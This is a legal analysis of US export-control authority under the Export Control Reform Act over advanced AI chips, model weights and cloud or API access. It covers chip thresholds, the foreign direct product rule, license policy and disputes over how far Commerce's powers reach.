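# Export Control Reform Act Authority over AI Chips, Model Weights and Cloud Access

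## How United States export control works

The United States government restricts which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, where they may go and who may use them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA, or the Act) governs products with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act by writing and enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Much of the EAR covers products that have little to do with artificial intelligence, such as machine tools, toxins and marine equipment. Since October 2022, BIS has widened its controls on advanced computing, largely to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS has also extended its controls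 beyond chips. In January 2025 it added an entry for the weights of trained models, in June 2026 it required licenses for two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on foreign data centers that rent out computing power. It is disputed how far a statute written for things that cross borders can cover models and rented computing power.

Two other departments run related systems. State licenses weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act, and Treasury administers economic sanctions. Sanctions depend on who is party to a deal, while Commerce's controls usually start with the product (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

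The modern system dates from 1940, when Congress authorized the President to control exports of military equipment. For decades afterward, Congress renewed and rewrote that authority in laws with expiry dates, including the Export Administration Act of 1979, from which the present EAR grew. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) recounts that Congress let its export control authority lapse repeatedly in the 1980s and 1990s, and each time the President kept the controls in place under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute for national emergencies. Apart from one ten-month renewal in 2000 and 2001, the system ran on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018. ECRA repealed the 1979 act and has no expiry date. It changed rather little for exporters at first, and most of the terms lawyers now apply to AI models are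 older than the models. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after enactment, concludes that the Act essentially codified practices and definitions that had evolved since 1979, with a new process for emerging technologies as the notable addition.

### A chip, a set of weights and an API

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple calculations at once. Developers link large numbers of these chips in data centers to train a model. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, stored as files. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run a copy. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model over a network and get answers back, without the customer holding the weights or the chips.

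A single AI service can involve chips, model weights and cloud access, since an API request goes to chips that have loaded the weights and compute the reply. The three differ greatly for export law. A chip is a physical good, and weights are files that someone can copy or steal. With an API call, only the request and the reply have to cross a border.

Suppose a company in California trains a language model on chips in Oregon. It keeps the weights private, making this a closed-weight model, and stores a copy on a server in Ireland. It also owns a data center in Malaysia, where it rents chips to a Singapore firm whose parent company is headquartered in Beijing. That firm also uses the model through the company's API. One of the engineers in California is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Export law might apply at several points in this business, and at some of them it is clear whether it does.

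### What the regulations cover

Controls under the Act apply to an "item", which Congress defined in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* as a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information, in tangible or intangible form, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An item is dual-use if it has civilian applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. Cremean classes many sales of commercial AI as dual-use because the same product can serve a business and an army. The chips in Oregon and Malaysia are plainly commodities, but whether the weights are an item at all is open to argument.

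Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is, apart from listed exclusions. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled US content, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, which can include a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia.

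Being "subject to the EAR" does not by itself mean that anyone needs a license, and much ordinary trade in covered goods goes ahead without one.

Under BIS's rule on published information, technology and software fall outside the EAR if the owner has published them, meaning made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. If the California company posted its weights for anyone to download and share, it would have a strong argument that the regulations no longer covered them. Disputes about weights therefore mostly concern closed-weight models.

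### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move.

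Training the model in Oregon is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer, as long as everything stays where it is and no controlled information reaches a foreign person. Sending chips to Malaysia is an export. If the company later moves some of them to a site in Indonesia, that is a reexport, and if it sells them to a neighboring firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. The company must check at each step whether it needs a license, and later owners of the chips must do the same.

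Copying the weights to Ireland also appears to be an export, if weights are an item, because electronic transmissions count as well as physical shipments. But under a BIS exception, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects it and the owner does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The means of decryption also may not go to any third party. The exception suits an encrypted backup better than a working copy, since a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

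A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Although nothing leaves the country, BIS treats the release as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

For the engineer that country is India, so the company needs a license only where it would need one to send the same material there. A colleague with a green card or refugee status is not a foreign person under the Act, so the rule does not apply to them. According to University of Pittsburgh guidance, a foreign person in the United States needs no license to operate a controlled item but may need one to receive its technology or source code. The engineer can therefore run jobs on the Oregon chips without a license, but may need one to study the details of how to manufacture them. Whether the engineer needs a license to access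 the weights is less certain. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, so the answer depends largely on whether weights count as technology, source code or something closer to object code.

In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications, about 4 percent of all the applications it received. Fergusson and colleagues report that about 44 percent of the deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

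The remaining case is API access. The firm in Singapore sends text and gets text back, while the chips and the weights stay where they are. It is disputed whether such use "releases" anything to the customer, and renting chips over a network raises much the same question.

### The Commerce Control List

Most license requirements begin with the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* describes its ten numbered categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9). Each category has the same five lettered groups: equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, while 090 falls in the range that BIS uses for national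 security controls.

The entry for model weights was 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS had classified weights as technology rather than software (group D). BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99. The California company's weights are probably now EAR99, if they are an item and no other entry describes them.

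Whether an item needs a license depends on its destination as well as its classification. Each control list entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security (NS) or anti-terrorism (AT). The exporter looks these up on a Country Chart, where an X marks each combination of reason and country that requires a license. In an example from BIS, an exporter wants to send an item to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant NS column but not in the AT column, and one X is enough to require a license. For some entries, the exporter instead consults country rules elsewhere in the EAR.

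The exporter may still avoid applying for a license by using a license exception, a standing permission with conditions written into the regulations. The item bound for Chad is too expensive for an exception that covers shipments of up to $5,000, but another exception may apply. If a shipment is subject to several license requirements, the exporter needs an exception for each one to avoid applying.

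### Controls on the use and the user

End-use and end-user controls require a license because of what an item will do or who will have it, even where the list and the country chart would not require one. They cover harmful uses of otherwise harmless products, which a list cannot fully capture, and they generally depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, as they stood in 2025, required a company to get a license to send any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if it knew that the item would help make chips at an advanced chip factory in China.

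The two kinds of control can lead to different results for the same hardware, as the Malaysian data center shows. BIS's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Malaysia to the countries for which advanced chips need a license. It exempted shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, provided certain reports reach the government. The California company could use that exemption to ship chips to its own data center. But the same rule contains an end-use control. As Morrison Foerster describe it, an exporter needs a license for any destination in the world if it knows that the chips will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The customer in Singapore has a parent in Beijing, so a large enough rental contract would make a license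 necessary. This would be true even if the company signed the contract after the chips had arrived, because the change of use would be an in-country transfer.

BIS can also require a particular exporter to get a license for specified transactions by sending it a notice called an is-informed letter. BIS sends these letters without issuing a public rule, and other companies may not know about them.

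### How the government decides on a license

An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, and officials review the application under a policy set out in the EAR. Under a presumption of denial, they reject the application unless the exporter can show good reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless there is good reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they start without either presumption. These policies can matter more in practice than the license requirement, since a requirement with a presumption of denial is close to a ban.

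BIS can also change its license review policy without changing the list of controlled items. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a license, but sellers who met the rule's conditions now had a better chance of getting one. According to the text filed with the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and the recipient had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A hardware license can therefore also regulate later remote use of that hardware.

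The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any license application submitted to BIS. According to Fergusson and colleagues, Commerce has nine days from registration to act on an application or refer it, and a reviewing department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of the four department heads, and finally to the President, to whom the Act gives the underlying authority. The interagency stages should take no more than 90 days, although requests for more information can pause that period, and the President has no deadline. When BIS denies a license, it must give the legal basis and say what changes might lead it to reconsider.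 The applicant can appeal, for instance by showing that buyers can readily get a comparable product from outside the United States.

The formal division of labor among agencies is a poor guide to who writes the rules, which is a separate process from granting licenses. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which has a regular seat on the bodies that review licenses.

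## What the Export Control Reform Act authorizes

An export rule must have a basis in the Act. The general authority is in four sections of Title 50 of the U.S. Code: a statement of policy (section 4811), the powers of the President (4812), the powers of the Secretary of Commerce (4813) and standards for licensing (4815). The emerging-technology provision is a separate grant of authority with its own procedure.

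### The policy statement

The Act's opening policy statement has more legal effect than such statements often do, because Congress tied the Act's powers to it. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President imposes controls to carry out the policy set out in ten numbered paragraphs, and an eleventh paragraph permits use of the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in those ten.

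The first paragraph allows export controls only after officials have fully considered the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. The second is to restrict items where this is necessary to further US foreign policy significantly or to meet declared international obligations. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2022), summarized the Act in much the same terms when it ruled on a suit by FedEx.

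The second paragraph is a longer list of purposes. They include keeping items from being used in weapons proliferation, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure and military programs that pose a threat. Others are preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defense industrial base, and carrying out foreign policy, including on human rights and democracy. The other paragraphs mix aims with advice on administration. Under them, the United States should keep its lead in science and manufacturing, coordinate its controls with other countries, and run a transparent and predictable system.

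Read literally, the eleventh paragraph would forbid nearly every control BIS has issued. A license requirement for toxins does not help NATO forces work together, and a control on chips bound for China reduces American firms' sales, which is hard to reconcile with the paragraph on competitiveness. Some of the ten paragraphs are not really objectives, including one that is partly an observation that unilateral controls on widely available goods tend to work poorly.

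Two other readings are more plausible. The limit may apply to the authority as a whole, so that the export control system must serve all ten paragraphs while a single rule may serve only a few. Or each rule may need at least one listed purpose, with officials taking account of the rest. The second reading gives the word "only" more effect, and it fits the duty to weigh competitiveness when imposing controls. On that reading, an aim outside the ten paragraphs, such as raising money, cannot support a rule. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that a demand for a share of Nvidia's China chip sales had nothing to do with security or foreign policy. This objection is separate from the Act's ban on license fees.

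### Power over items

The President must control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether by Americans or foreigners, of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Congress did not define that phrase, so BIS has set the scope through its own rules, including the foreign direct product rule. Congress has since built on those rules with a 2024 statute that applies direct product rules to Iran.

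Congress told the President to impose controls whether a transfer happens under a purchase order, within one company, in a joint venture or because someone decided to make it. If weights are an item, the California company therefore could not avoid the Act by sending them to its own server in Ireland instead of selling them.

### Power over the activities of US persons

A second power applies even when no item moves. The President must control activities of US persons, wherever they are, that relate to specific nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, factories for chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or certain foreign government services. In the 2018 text, these were "foreign military intelligence services", meaning the intelligence arms of foreign militaries. In December 2022 Congress changed the phrase to "foreign military, security, or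 intelligence services", which also covers armies, security services and civilian spy agencies.

Of the Act's general powers, this one comes closest to regulating services as such. If the company's staff in California advised a foreign intelligence agency on training a model, the government could regulate that work even if no chip or file left the country. It could not use this power merely because a foreign business paid for API access. The activity must relate to a specific weapon, plant, project or agency of a kind the Act lists, and the list does not include AI.

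The U.S. Code defines "United States person" to include anyone in the United States, so the Indian engineer is both a US person and a foreign person under its definitions. Releasing controlled technology to the engineer can be a deemed export, and the engineer's work for a foreign intelligence agency would fall under the activity power.

The Act's provisions for putting this power into effect leave an awkward gap. The U.S. Code requires licenses for a wide range of support, from design to repair and related services, but only when the support is for the weapons and nuclear projects it lists. That list omits foreign military, security and intelligence services, as does the provision that lets Commerce notify individual US persons that such support needs a license. BIS can answer that the list is not exhaustive, because it says only what the covered items "include", though it is hard to call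 an intelligence agency an item. BIS has a better argument from the President's general duty to regulate all the activities listed in the Act.

### The Secretary's powers and the licensing standards

The Secretary of Commerce acts for the President and consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* lists sixteen things the Secretary must do, and as of February 2026 Congress had not changed them since 2018. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled items, requires licenses for them, and may attach conditions to a license or revoke it. A second list covers foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States. The Secretary can also demand information, seize goods and create license exceptions.

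Two of the sixteen have been especially useful for AI. One is a process for telling a particular person that an export needs a license, which is the general statutory basis for is-informed letters. The other is a catch-all power to "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law prohibits it.

A less familiar item on the list requires the Secretary to have a process for finding out whether foreign products of similar quality are available in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective, and a way to address the problem. A chipmaker could use this to argue that Chinese chips already do the job of the ones it wants to sell. But the Act does not require BIS to lift the control in that case.

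The licensing standards, in the U.S. Code's *Licensing*, are mostly procedural. They call for interagency review, quick decisions and openness with applicants. Congress also expressed its "sense" that most decisions should take no more than 30 days, but this does not bind BIS.

One standard is substantive. BIS must deny a license if the export would significantly harm the defense industrial base. Congress defined that harm as a reduction in one of three things:

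- the availability of US-made items that the government is likely to buy for national security,
- US production of items that came out of federally funded defense research,
- the employment of Americans whose skills are needed to keep making such items in the United States.

This ground may matter little for many AI chips. Nvidia's H200, for instance, is made in Taiwan, as Dong notes, so a shortage of H200s would not obviously reduce the supply of a US-made item.

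Congress added a reporting duty in August 2025 through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). Two congressional committees are to receive details of license applications involving companies that are both in arms-embargoed countries and on certain BIS restricted-party lists. The details include the applicant, the item, its estimated value and the decision. The Act does not change which licenses BIS may grant.

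### Item, export and purpose

Outside the activity power, a control is authorized only if the thing controlled is an item, the act is an export (or a reexport or in-country transfer), and the purpose is one that Congress listed. Arguments about AI and export control often confuse these three requirements with one another.

Excellent evidence that the Singapore customer is working for the Chinese military would establish a policy reason to restrict the customer's access to the model. It would not show that a reply from an API is an item, or that letting the customer use the model is an export. Likewise, a chip is an item and shipping it to Malaysia is an export, but BIS still needs a reason from the policy statement to require a license.

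Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control when it restricts a model: its weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the Act most easily, in Rozenshtein's view, because they are "the actual technology item itself", but API customers never receive them. Outputs do reach customers, and some might count as technology if they contain information necessary for a controlled product, such as software for cyberattacks. Access is the hardest to fit because it is far from clear that remote use is an export.

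Congress used "means" to define "item" and "in-country transfer", but "includes" to define "export", "reexport" and "technology". In ordinary legal drafting, "includes" leaves a definition open to things it doesn't list, while "means" closes it. The government therefore has some textual room to argue for new forms of export. It has less room to argue for new kinds of item, unless they qualify as technology.

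Much of this difficulty does not arise with hardware, because a rule on renting out chips can be based on the chips' shipment, which clearly passes the first two tests.

### Allies

The President's power over items has no country limit, so BIS can require a license to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world, including Britain and Japan. The AI Diffusion Rule did roughly this. Congress also wrote a separate license requirement for governments that support terrorism, so it knew how to single out countries when it wanted to. Including allies is sensible because buyers can resell chips, and a license requirement lets the government check where they end up.

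The policy statement still gives exporters some arguments against broad controls. Congress named military cooperation with NATO and other close allies as a purpose of the Act, wanted controls to focus on core technologies, and said that unilateral controls should protect specific US interests. Britain's own use of American chips poses little threat to the United States, so a worldwide requirement is easiest to defend if BIS explains the risk of diversion and uses exceptions to let most allied trade through. A flat worldwide ban would be much harder to reconcile with the instruction to go no further than necessary.

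The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those inside the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented but treats the use of an individual letter as fairly routine.

### Economic leadership

BIS's authority to impose a control simply to keep American companies ahead is less clear. Cremean reads the policy statement as allowing controls whenever US market leadership is under threat, although other parts of the Act restrain their use. Fergusson and colleagues describe ECRA as the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security.

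Cremean's reading seems too generous. The paragraph on leadership calls it a requirement of national security, but also says that leadership depends on American firms competing in global markets, and that officials must keep evaluating controls to avoid harming that leadership. This is mainly a reason to limit controls. The history supports this too. Fergusson and colleagues recount that in the Export Control Act of 1949, Congress made protecting the domestic economy a separate purpose, alongside foreign policy and national security. The 2018 list of purposes has no equivalent, apart from the defense industrial base.

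The provisions on the President's powers better support controls meant to preserve US technological leadership, because in them Congress directed the President to maintain that leadership and to protect American advances by prohibiting unauthorized transfers of technology to foreign persons. The government would rarely need to rely on this directive alone to control AI chips, because the same chips can train military and commercial systems. A control justified only by an American chatbot's market share would test the limits of this authority, and the government would probably have to defend it as foreign policy.

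### Product safety at home

Officials might decide that a model is unsafe for anyone to use because its filters fail and any user can get help breaking into computer systems. Restricting some foreign uses would serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as preventing attacks on critical infrastructure. But when an American in Ohio uses the model, there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer. The Act's general powers give Commerce no direct way to recall the model or set a safety standard for it in the United States.

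A restriction on foreigners can also cut off users in the United States. Rozenshtein reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours of the June letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had described the order as a last resort after the company refused to fix a vulnerability or pull the model. Anthropic disputes important parts of that account. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have few tools other than private, one-off directives like this one.

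The objection is that Congress did not list the safety of American consumers among the Act's purposes. The government can reply that a control with a genuine export purpose does not become unlawful because officials also welcome its domestic effects. That reply is serious, but the government would still have to justify the extent of the control.

The Act permits controls only as far as necessary, and a ban on every foreign national, including Canadian engineers, covers far more people than those likely to attack American infrastructure.

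License conditions are a more modest option. If foreign access to a model does need a license, BIS could grant one on the condition that the company improve its filters. American users would probably get the improved version too.

### How emergency powers compare

Before ECRA, export controls relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Unlike ECRA, IEEPA requires the President to declare a national emergency first. The President can then regulate nearly any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, including "transactions", even if no item crosses a border. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services. IEEPA is in this respect a more natural fit than ECRA for an API or rented computing power, because a contract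 for a service is a transaction wherever the computer is.

IEEPA's Berman Amendment also exempts information and informational materials. Section 4813(b) bars the use of ECRA against any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect, with an exception concerning donations, so the government cannot avoid the Berman Amendment just by choosing ECRA. The Harvard Law Review essay nonetheless describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. It is less clear how far the amendment would protect weights or outputs, since it excludes some information already under export control.

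Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order and raised the informational-materials argument. The company also contends that the order exceeds what ECRA authorizes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

### The broad reading and the narrow reading

The broad reading of ECRA relies on the Secretary's residual power. Its strongest support is Judge Gregory Katsas's 2022 D.C. Circuit opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. Commerce had put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports. Commerce cited forced labor, which Changji denied using. The company argued that Congress had told the Secretary to list threats related to weapons, terrorism, military programs and infrastructure, and that human rights appear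 only in a different part of the policy statement.

Katsas held that listing human rights abusers "falls comfortably within" the residual power. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, and nothing in the Act forbids adding a company to the list for that reason. Changji argued that by naming some grounds Congress had excluded others, and that a general power should not override a specific one or make it redundant. Katsas saw no conflict, because the specific provision *requires* listing on some grounds while the residual power *permits* it on others. The company had also conceded that the Secretary could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers, so its remaining objection was mostly to the choice of list.

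On the broad reading, the same power could support new controls on AI services if they were necessary to keep American technology from a foreign military. The open-ended definitions of "export" and "technology" also support this reading. But the decision is weaker support than it first appears. The court was ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, asked only whether Commerce had plainly violated a clear command, and gave the executive extra deference on foreign affairs. The dispute was also about purpose, and nobody doubted that the goods Changji wanted were items or that sending them would be an export.

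The narrow reading depends on the words "to carry out this subchapter". The subchapter gives the President power over transfers of items and over a limited set of activities by US persons. The Secretary acts on the President's behalf, so it would be odd if the residual power let the Secretary regulate subjects outside the President's own powers. Congress also expressly covered services in a provision tied to weapons and nuclear projects, and in 2022 it added more foreign agencies to the activity power. Those lists would be largely unnecessary if Commerce could already regulate any service that raised a security concern.

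The government could borrow Katsas's answer that the lists cover what officials must regulate, while the residual power covers what they may regulate. That argument works well for adding a reason to restrict ordinary exports, but less well for adding a new subject of regulation, because the limits on the President's powers would then have very little effect. On the text alone, the narrow reading seems better on what Commerce may control, and the broad reading seems better on its reasons for doing so.

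As Akin Gump observed, the Act largely codified past practice, which helps both the government and companies that challenge its controls. Deemed exports were an established part of BIS policy, which strengthens the government's case for authority over foreign employees who handle controlled technology. But BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, so a company challenging a control on API access could argue that Congress codified that policy too.

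## Controls on advanced chips

Advanced chips are the easiest items to control under the Act. A chip is a commodity, sending one abroad is an export, and controlling processors that can train military AI systems fits the Act's aim of limiting other countries' military potential. The legal difficulties involve chips that never pass through the United States, letters that regulate a single company, and licenses that the government has tied to payments.

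### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The controls began on 26 August 2022, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send its A100 or forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. According to Nvidia's securities filing, officials were concerned that the chips might reach military users.

Six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned this into a general control. The new entry, ECCN 3A090, covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992, so it was only just covered.

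The same rule required licenses for US persons who helped to develop or produce certain chips in China. This requirement rests on the Act's power over activities. Its legal basis is weaker because Congress tied that power to weapons programs and foreign security agencies and did not mention chip factories.

Nvidia responded to the hardware control with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second. These chips kept most of the processing speed that made the originals useful for AI. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, therefore dropped the link-speed test and rewrote 3A090 to use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

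### How BIS measures a chip

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its theoretical peak:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the formula gives both modes roughly the same score. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

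Performance density is TPP divided by die area, the size in square millimeters of the silicon that does the computing. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area. The thresholds for processors are:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
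| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800, which spares most gaming hardware.

The H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold in paragraph .a. Nvidia also advertises twice this speed for data in which many values are zero, but the formula excludes the higher figure. The die measures 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is about 19.

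Density matters because a buyer can link small chips together. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 19, and paragraph .a would cover all eight. Chips from a ten-way split would fall outside the paragraph, at about 1,580 each, but the buyer would have to wire up many more parts.

The H20 shows how precisely a company can design a chip to these thresholds. It performs 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulate operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia used the same large die with much of its computing capacity disabled, so the density is only about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which 3A090 would have covered a chip with a TPP above 1,600. The H20 was therefore outside 3A090.

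The H20 was still useful for running trained models, which often depends less on arithmetic speed than on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 could fetch 4 terabytes per second, more than the standard H100. Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory.

### The 2025 letter

BIS closed this gap with another letter, informing Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a license to send the H20 to China or any other D:5 country. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and it applied to shipments to companies headquartered in those countries. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

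The letter required a license for a chip that fell outside BIS's published thresholds. The Act's text favors BIS's authority to do this, although it might look like an evasion of the list. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter uses "controlled" to describe any item subject to US jurisdiction under the Act, whether or not it meets the thresholds of a particular entry. The Secretary may require licenses for controlled items and may do so by notifying one person.

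BIS can probably use individual notices to require licenses for chips shipped between foreign countries, because its general licensing power covers reexports and does not require it to act by public rule. A challenger could still argue that a notice cannot cover a chip sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Shenzhen, because the chip has not left the United States. The U.S. Code provision on individual notices covers licenses "required to export", whereas the neighboring provisions list exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

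The stronger complaint is about fairness, because the Act's policy statement calls for a transparent and predictable system and Nvidia had built a product to fit the published numbers. The terms became public because Nvidia, as a listed company, disclosed them to investors.

### Chips made abroad

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the controls would accomplish little if they applied only to shipments from American ports. The foreign direct product rule deals with this. Take a hypothetical British company that designs a data-center chip with a TPP of 6,000 and has a Taiwanese factory make it. The company wants to ship the finished chips from Taiwan to Beijing. No American firm is a party to the sale. Under BIS's regulation on foreign-produced items, the analysis runs as follows:

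1. The chip must be of a covered kind. Any chip described in 3A090 qualifies, and a TPP of 6,000 is above the 4,800 threshold.
2. The chip must have a specified link to US technology. One kind of link is direct: the chip is itself the product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. The other runs through the factory. It is enough that a "major component" of the plant, meaning equipment essential to production or testing, is the product of listed US-origin technology. One American-designed etching machine could supply the link, even if its maker had assembled it in Singapore.
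3. The seller must know that the chip is going to a covered destination. For advanced computing chips that now means anywhere in the world, so the test is nearly always met.
4. The chip is then subject to the EAR, and the seller checks whether this sale needs a license. A sale to Beijing does. A sale to an ordinary Japanese customer generally doesn't.

The factory link gives the rule its reach, since a leading-edge chip factory without any American-designed equipment would be hard to find.

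A chip factory may not know what a customer's chip is for, or the customer may lie about it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore created a presumption that certain advanced logic chips exported by chip factories and packaging companies fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. The exporter can overcome the presumption in several ways, such as by dealing with a BIS-approved designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed those options for designers in certain countries.

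Two provisions of the Act support the rule. The first requires the President to control transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", so it doesn't matter that no American firm is a party to the sale. The second defines a reexport without requiring that the item was ever in the United States. The British company's shipment fits both provisions if the chip is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

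The Act's reach depends mostly on that condition, but the Act doesn't say what satisfies it. Other governments have objected to broad interpretations before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, and a Dutch court refused to recognize the order because it found no basis for it in international law.

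BIS's best reply is that the EAR already contained a direct product rule when Congress passed the Act in 2018, and Congress gave no sign of wanting to end it. But that rule was much narrower, covering goods made with certain sensitive technology, or in plants built with it, only when they were going to a limited set of countries. That precedent is good evidence that Congress accepted some control over foreign-made goods, but weaker evidence that it accepted control over shipments to destinations worldwide. The 2024 statute that applies direct product rules to Iran also supports BIS's position, because the chip rules were in force by then and Congress extended the use of such rules instead of cutting it back.

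### The position in late 2026

Entry 3A090 still uses the 2023 thresholds, with a third paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule restored license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, BIS's lists of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. The rule also added five countries, removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, and kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for chips. A license is also required for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate.

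For China itself, the biggest change came in January 2026, when BIS opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (about 15,800) but faster memory, is well within both limits. It became eligible for a license nine months after the government restricted the H20, even though it has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

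The applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. It must also give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. If the Chinese buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's agreement to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license. Because this condition attaches to the export of a chip, BIS can restrict transfers of some weights without deciding whether weights are an item.

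BIS justified the change as preserving American leadership in AI. In the agency's press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Act probably leaves this policy judgment to the executive. But the more officials stress the benefits of selling the H200 to China, the harder it becomes to defend strict controls on weaker chips elsewhere.

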